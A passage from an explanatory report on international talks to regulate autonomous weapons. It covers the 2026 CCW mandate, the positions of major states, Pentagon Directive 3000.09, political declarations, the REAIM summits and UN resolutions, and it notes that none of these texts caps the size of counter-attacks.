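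The conference agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", the conference's president said in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Anews, a Turkish broadcaster, reports that the GGE may develop the instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol.

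Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one. The change of verb lets states that oppose a treaty take part in the drafting without accepting that a treaty will follow. Since the group still works by consensus, those states can block a binding protocol in 2028.

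Published counts of support for a treaty vary because they measure different things:

- Seventy-six states had backed negotiations by September, according to Human Rights Watch. Seventy of them are CCW parties, about 55% of the 128.
- Around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time at the November conference, according to Khaama Press, an Afghan news agency relaying Reuters.
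- The ICRC counts 163 states behind an October 2026 call for negotiations in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament.

Under Article 8 of the CCW, a majority of the parties can require a conference on a new protocol, an option Panama suggested exploring. By custom, however, that conference would also decide by consensus. Supporters could instead negotiate a separate treaty outside the CCW, as states did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. That would avoid the veto that consensus gives each state, but the treaty would bind only the states that join it. South Africa, which wants negotiations, warned against moving the subject out of the CCW.

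### Where the main states stand

The United States praised the GGE's report in September and asked for a multi-year mandate with more meetings each year. It wanted expert subgroups, further work on how existing IHL applies, and voluntary exchanges about national practice. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* says the United States has consistently opposed fixed formulas such as "meaningful human control". According to Yeni Şafak, it also opposed a binding agreement in November.

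Russia told the same September meeting that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions or prohibitions. It called human control an important element in complying with IHL but wanted each state to choose the form and methods of that control. The Arms Control Association (2026) reports that, at separate UN talks on military AI, Russia's representative was "adamantly opposed" to any binding measures. Russia's position does not commit it to keeping humans able to intervene after a weapon is activated, because a state that chooses its own form of control could decide that activating the weapon is enough.

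China welcomed the report and supported the continued development of rules, but asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* argues that China's approach keeps a rhetorical commitment to human control while leaving ample room for interpretation. China's earlier definition of "unacceptable" weapons has the same weakness, because it apparently excludes any weapon that someone can switch off.

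Israel maintains that existing IHL is enough to regulate weapons with autonomous functions. Khaama Press lists Israel, the United States and Russia among those that opposed the treaty proposal in November.

Several governments take positions in between. France said it could accept a mandate to negotiate but would work towards one that had consensus. Switzerland prefers a binding instrument but would accept a mixture of binding and political commitments. India called the agreed elements a balanced foundation and wanted enough time to deliberate further, because the technology is evolving rapidly and rules should not impede legitimate research. It also said talks on an instrument should take account of every state's concerns, since states "inhabit different security realities".

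Austria argued that another mandate merely to deliberate would settle none of the outstanding questions. The ICRC wants the eventual treaty to go further than the GGE's drafts. In a working paper for the September session, the ICRC (2026) proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly. Under its proposal, other autonomous weapons could strike only "military objectives by nature", such as a tank or an air-defence radar. A farmhouse occupied by soldiers would be off limits, because it is a target only while they use it. The ICRC's rule would probably allow the patrol ship's system to strike the coastal radar by itself if the system met the other requirements, but it would not limit the strike according to what the drones had done.

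### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023, already sets internal rules on both points for the American armed forces. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An autonomous weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must end the attack or ask an operator for further input. Operators must also have clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off.

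The Pentagon requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for urgent military need. Supervised systems defending crewed ships and bases were already exempt from this review, and in 2023 the Pentagon extended the exemption to supervised systems defending deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

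The patrol ship's interceptor would fit the exemption as long as an operator supervised it. A function that automatically struck launchers on the coast would be harder to fit, because the exemption for crewed ships covers intercepting attacks. Senior officials reviewing the function could still approve it if it met the other requirements. The directive does not require them to compare the function's force with that of the expected attack.

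A defence secretary can change the directive without a vote in Congress, but the defence authorisation act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change.

### Political declarations and UN resolutions

The United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. More than fifty states have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not. The final version, published that November, says states should have safeguards that let them respond to unintended behaviour, "for example by disengaging or deactivating deployed systems". This is the clearest reference to stopping a system in any of the political declarations. But deactivation is only an example, and the clause covers only unintended behaviour, so it would not help an officer whose system was working as designed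 when a ceasefire began.

The Netherlands and South Korea started another series of meetings, the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, about sixty states, but not China, endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" that calls for appropriate human involvement, including measures on human judgment and control over the use of force. The blueprint warns of escalation but proposes no limit on counter-attacks.

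The third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, attracted less support. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed its declaration, and the United States and China did not sign. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, says that China, Israel, Russia and the United States refused to sign a joint declaration, apparently this one. It also quotes a Russian diplomat who said in 2023 that many delegations put human control first, but that for Russia "the priorities are somewhat different".

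The UN General Assembly has passed resolutions on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. In December 2024, 166 states voted for one and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. The United States joined the opponents the following year. The First Committee's resolution of October 2026 called for negotiations on an instrument, according to the ICRC's statement in Anews, but the CCW conference did not follow that call a month later. The opponents are a small minority, but they include the states with the most advanced weapons.

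### The official talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but did not issue a joint text. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology industry.

The two governments have since reached the understandings on nuclear use and military operations described above. Both concern whether a person controls or takes part in a decision, not how much force that person may order. Participants in the unofficial dialogue that began in 2019 raised human oversight and the size of a response together, but the published understandings cover only human oversight.

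### No cap in the official texts

None of the official texts compared here limits a counter-attack according to the size of the attack that prompted it. The December draft has no such clause, and participants' accounts of the final GGE report and the ICRC's description of the October resolution don't mention one either.

| Text | Limits on operation | Ability to stop the system | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
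| GGE draft, 2025 | Targets, duration, area, number of engagements | Timely deactivation and/or self-destruction or similar | None |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Time and area that match commanders' intentions | Procedures for deactivation; the system ends an attack or asks for input if it cannot stay within its limits | Binds US forces |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Well-defined uses | Disengaging or deactivating as an example of a response to unintended behaviour | None |
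| REAIM blueprint, 2024 | None specified | Human judgment and control in general terms | None |

The GGE draft uses the word "proportionality", but only for the rule on civilian harm. A cap on counter-attacks would fit better under the law of self-defence, which the September changes made even less prominent. Bangladesh had wanted the text to refer to international law in general, partly because the law governing the use of force may also apply. The chair later described the final standard as "international law applicable in armed conflict", and Human Rights Watch reads it as IHL alone. States must still obey the law of self-defence, but the report gives them little reason to discuss it in the next two years.

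The limit on the number of engagements is the measure closest to a cap on the size of a counter-attack. A government could make it a cap by setting the number according to the particular attack, for example by allowing one strike on a launcher after an attack by four drones. If the weapon also needed new authorisation after a set number of engagements, as Norway has suggested, a person would have to decide on any larger reply. Israel and Canada would probably resist, since they did not accept even the existing list of measures as obligations.
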